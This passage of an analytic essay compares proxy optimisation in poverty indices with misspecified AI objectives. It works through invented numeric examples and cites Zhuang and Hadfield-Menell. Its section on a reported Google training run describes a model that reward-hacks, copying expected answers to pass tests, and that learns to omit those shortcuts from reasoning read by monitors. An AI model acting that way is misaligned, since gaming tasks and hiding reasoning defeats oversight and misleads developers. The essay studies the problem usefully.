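Whether that is a disaster depends on how low the minimum is. Under the second theorem, overall value eventually drops below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if every state of the world that is extreme enough is either impossible or bad. (In mathematical terms, for any given value, the set of feasible states with at least that value must be closed and bounded.) The second condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. As the system raises an attribute, each further gain adds less value and takes more from everything else.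 The result holds whichever attributes the designer includes, as long as at least one is left out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the system's objective because the others are harder to measure. Overall value is the sum of the four attributes. To represent users' limited attention, the model caps the sum of the attributes' squares at 100. The starting values in the table are invented, and for simplicity no attribute can go below zero.

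| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score rises throughout. Overall value also rises at first, so the system looks successful early on, but value then falls below its starting level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe overall value as the designer's preferences, but their proof would also hold if it were a measure of people's capabilities. A system that maximised the HDI would have no reason to protect people from violence or preserve their freedom of speech, and it would sacrifice both whenever that freed resources for health, schooling or income.

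They propose two remedies. One is to make the system leave everything outside its objective unchanged. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, but it is difficult to tell a system to preserve many things that nobody has written down. The other is for people to revise the objective regularly, each time including the attributes where an improvement currently matters most. This guarantees progress, up to a point, if the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. Revision also requires that the system never hinder people who want to change its objective. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, at least in the model.

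*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places this work among several proposals for limiting how hard a system optimises. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a different way an objective can go wrong, in which pursuing it corrupts the data. Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will happen, using arrests as a measure of crime. Heavily patrolled areas produce more arrests, which lead the next version of the software to send even more officers there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't cover this case because it assumes that more of whatever the objective measures is always good.

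### One budget, four formulas

An objective can also include every dimension and still neglect people. In this invented example, Farid, Gita and Hugo have scores out of ten for health, schooling and income. A score below 4 is a deprivation, and anyone with at least one deprivation counts as poor.

| Person | Health | Schooling | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Gita | 4 | 8 | 9 |
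| Hugo | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The government has four units of money. One unit buys one person a point of schooling or income, but a point of health costs two units. The next table shows the best way to spend the money under each formula. Both means use the average score in each dimension, as the HDI does.

| Formula | Best spending | Change | What goes unfunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Four points of schooling or income, for anyone | 4.89 to 5.33 | Everybody's health |
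| Geometric mean | Two points of health, for anyone | 4.46 to 4.85 | Hugo's schooling and income |
| *H* | Two points of health for Farid | 0.67 to 0.33 | Everything Hugo needs |
| *M0* | Two points of schooling and two of income for Hugo | 0.44 to 0.22 | Farid's health and Hugo's |

A government that maximises the arithmetic mean spends on whatever is cheapest to improve. Farid's only problem is his health, so he gets no help with it until schooling and income can't be raised any further. A government that maximises the geometric mean spends on health, because average health is so low. The three people's health scores add up to 7, their schooling scores to 18 and their income scores to 19. Spending the whole budget on health raises the product of these totals to 9 × 18 × 19 = 3,078, while spending it all on schooling and income raises it to at most 7 × 20 × 21 = 2,940. But neither mean depends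 on who receives the points, so the government could spend the whole health budget on Gita, the healthiest of the three, and get the same result.

Someone trying to lower *H* would give the money to Farid, because four units are enough to lift him out of poverty and Hugo would need ten. Someone trying to lower *M0* would give it to Hugo, because the same money removes two of his deprivations and only one of Farid's. Hugo's health, the lowest score in the table, stays at 1.

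If the government instead maximized the geometric mean of all nine scores, which in this simple case is equivalent to using UNDP's inequality adjustment, it would give Hugo one point in each dimension. Most readers might choose this plan too, because he is the worst off in all three. But he would still be below every cutoff, so measured poverty (*H* and *M0*) would not change even though the government had spent its whole budget on its poorest citizen.

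### A penalty on the wrong thing

In October 2026 Google described a case in which a measure improved while the thing it stood for got worse. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for reward hacking, which means raising the score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For instance, a model might make a program pass its tests by copying in the expected answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that in one training run a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

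| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The penalty mostly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. But if the 26 per cent reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

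Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model.

Newer models may take fewer shortcuts. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How reassuring this is depends on how the cheating was counted, because a count based on what models write about their own work would have shown an improvement in Google's run too.

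### Safeguards and their costs

Minimum conditions limit the damage from an incomplete objective. If the platform's designers require diversity and well-being to stay at 4 or above, the system stops with revenue and engagement at 5.8 each, and overall value ends at 19.7 instead of 14.1. But the designers then have to measure well-being, which they had left out because it was so hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem also implies that the system will push each protected attribute all the way down to its minimum, so the minimum has to be a level that people could accept permanently, not just in an emergency.

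Stopping at the halfway point would have been better still. But designers can recognise that point only if they can observe overall value, in which case they could have made it the objective. In practice, limiting optimisation means making modest changes and then checking the results, or using a method such as Heitzig and Potham's soft maximisation, which doesn't require the highest score. Costa Rica had an unplanned limit of this kind because some institutions had already committed money to existing beneficiaries, so they used the index only to choose new ones. Caution also means that people wait longer for benefits than they would under a bolder policy.

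Another safeguard is to keep some indicators out of the target and use them as a check. Income is not among the dimensions of Costa Rica's index, and income poverty fell from 22.4 to 20.0 per cent over the same four years. This doesn't prove that the budgets worked, but it makes it less likely that officials merely improved the indicators they were judged on. Google likewise noticed its problem because it looked for shortcuts in the solutions as well as in the reasoning. I think this is the most useful safeguard, since it can reveal failures that nobody predicted. But developers can easily lose it by adjusting the training until the held-back indicator looks good, which makes that indicator part of the target.

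Regularly revising an index helps deal with targets that are no longer informative. Colombian officials are reviewing the design of their index because deprivation in several of its dimensions is now very low and, in some places, no longer changes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this is the right time to revise because further gains in those dimensions matter less than gains elsewhere. But every revision makes years harder to compare, and a government could use a revision to drop an embarrassing indicator. An independent body can guard against that, but it may not last. CONEVAL, which had evaluated Mexico's programmes since 2004, closed in 2025.

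### A yearly survey and a training run

The comparison between national indices and AI training is limited, partly because training uses its score far more often. A government gets a new poverty figure every year or two. A training run can score millions of answers and adjust the model after each batch, so trial and error can find flaws in the score that no ministry would have time to discover. The gap is smaller when a government uses simulations. Costa Rica's analysts ran theirs to estimate the effect of one plan, but a government could test thousands and pick the one with the largest predicted fall in *H*. That plan would probably exploit the fact that *H* misses people like Hugo.

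Officials also know what an index is for. When Costa Rica's index favoured different areas from those an institution considered most urgent, the government sometimes changed the final list of programmes. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that an AI model can't tell a proxy from the task it stands for. That seems too strong, because the model in Google's run often used the language of hacking to describe its shortcuts. But recognising a shortcut affects training only if it changes the score, whereas an official who recognises one can refuse to take it, and may have to explain the choice to voters or a court. The lack of obvious harm in Costa Rica is therefore weak evidence that an AI system could safely maximise the same index.

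The comparison can also overstate the risk. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the things people value compete with each other, but among poor households they often go together. Conconi and colleagues note that children are more likely to be out of school or undernourished when the adults they live with have little education and no work. A programme that improves one indicator may therefore improve things that the index doesn't cover. The theorem describes the result of unlimited optimisation and doesn't establish how soon losses begin, so a government may never push far enough for the conflict to appear.

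AI developers have one advantage over governments because they can repeat the experiment. Google could compare its run with a similar one in which the penalty didn't reach the model's reasoning, while nobody can repeat Costa Rica's 2017 budget under the old rules.
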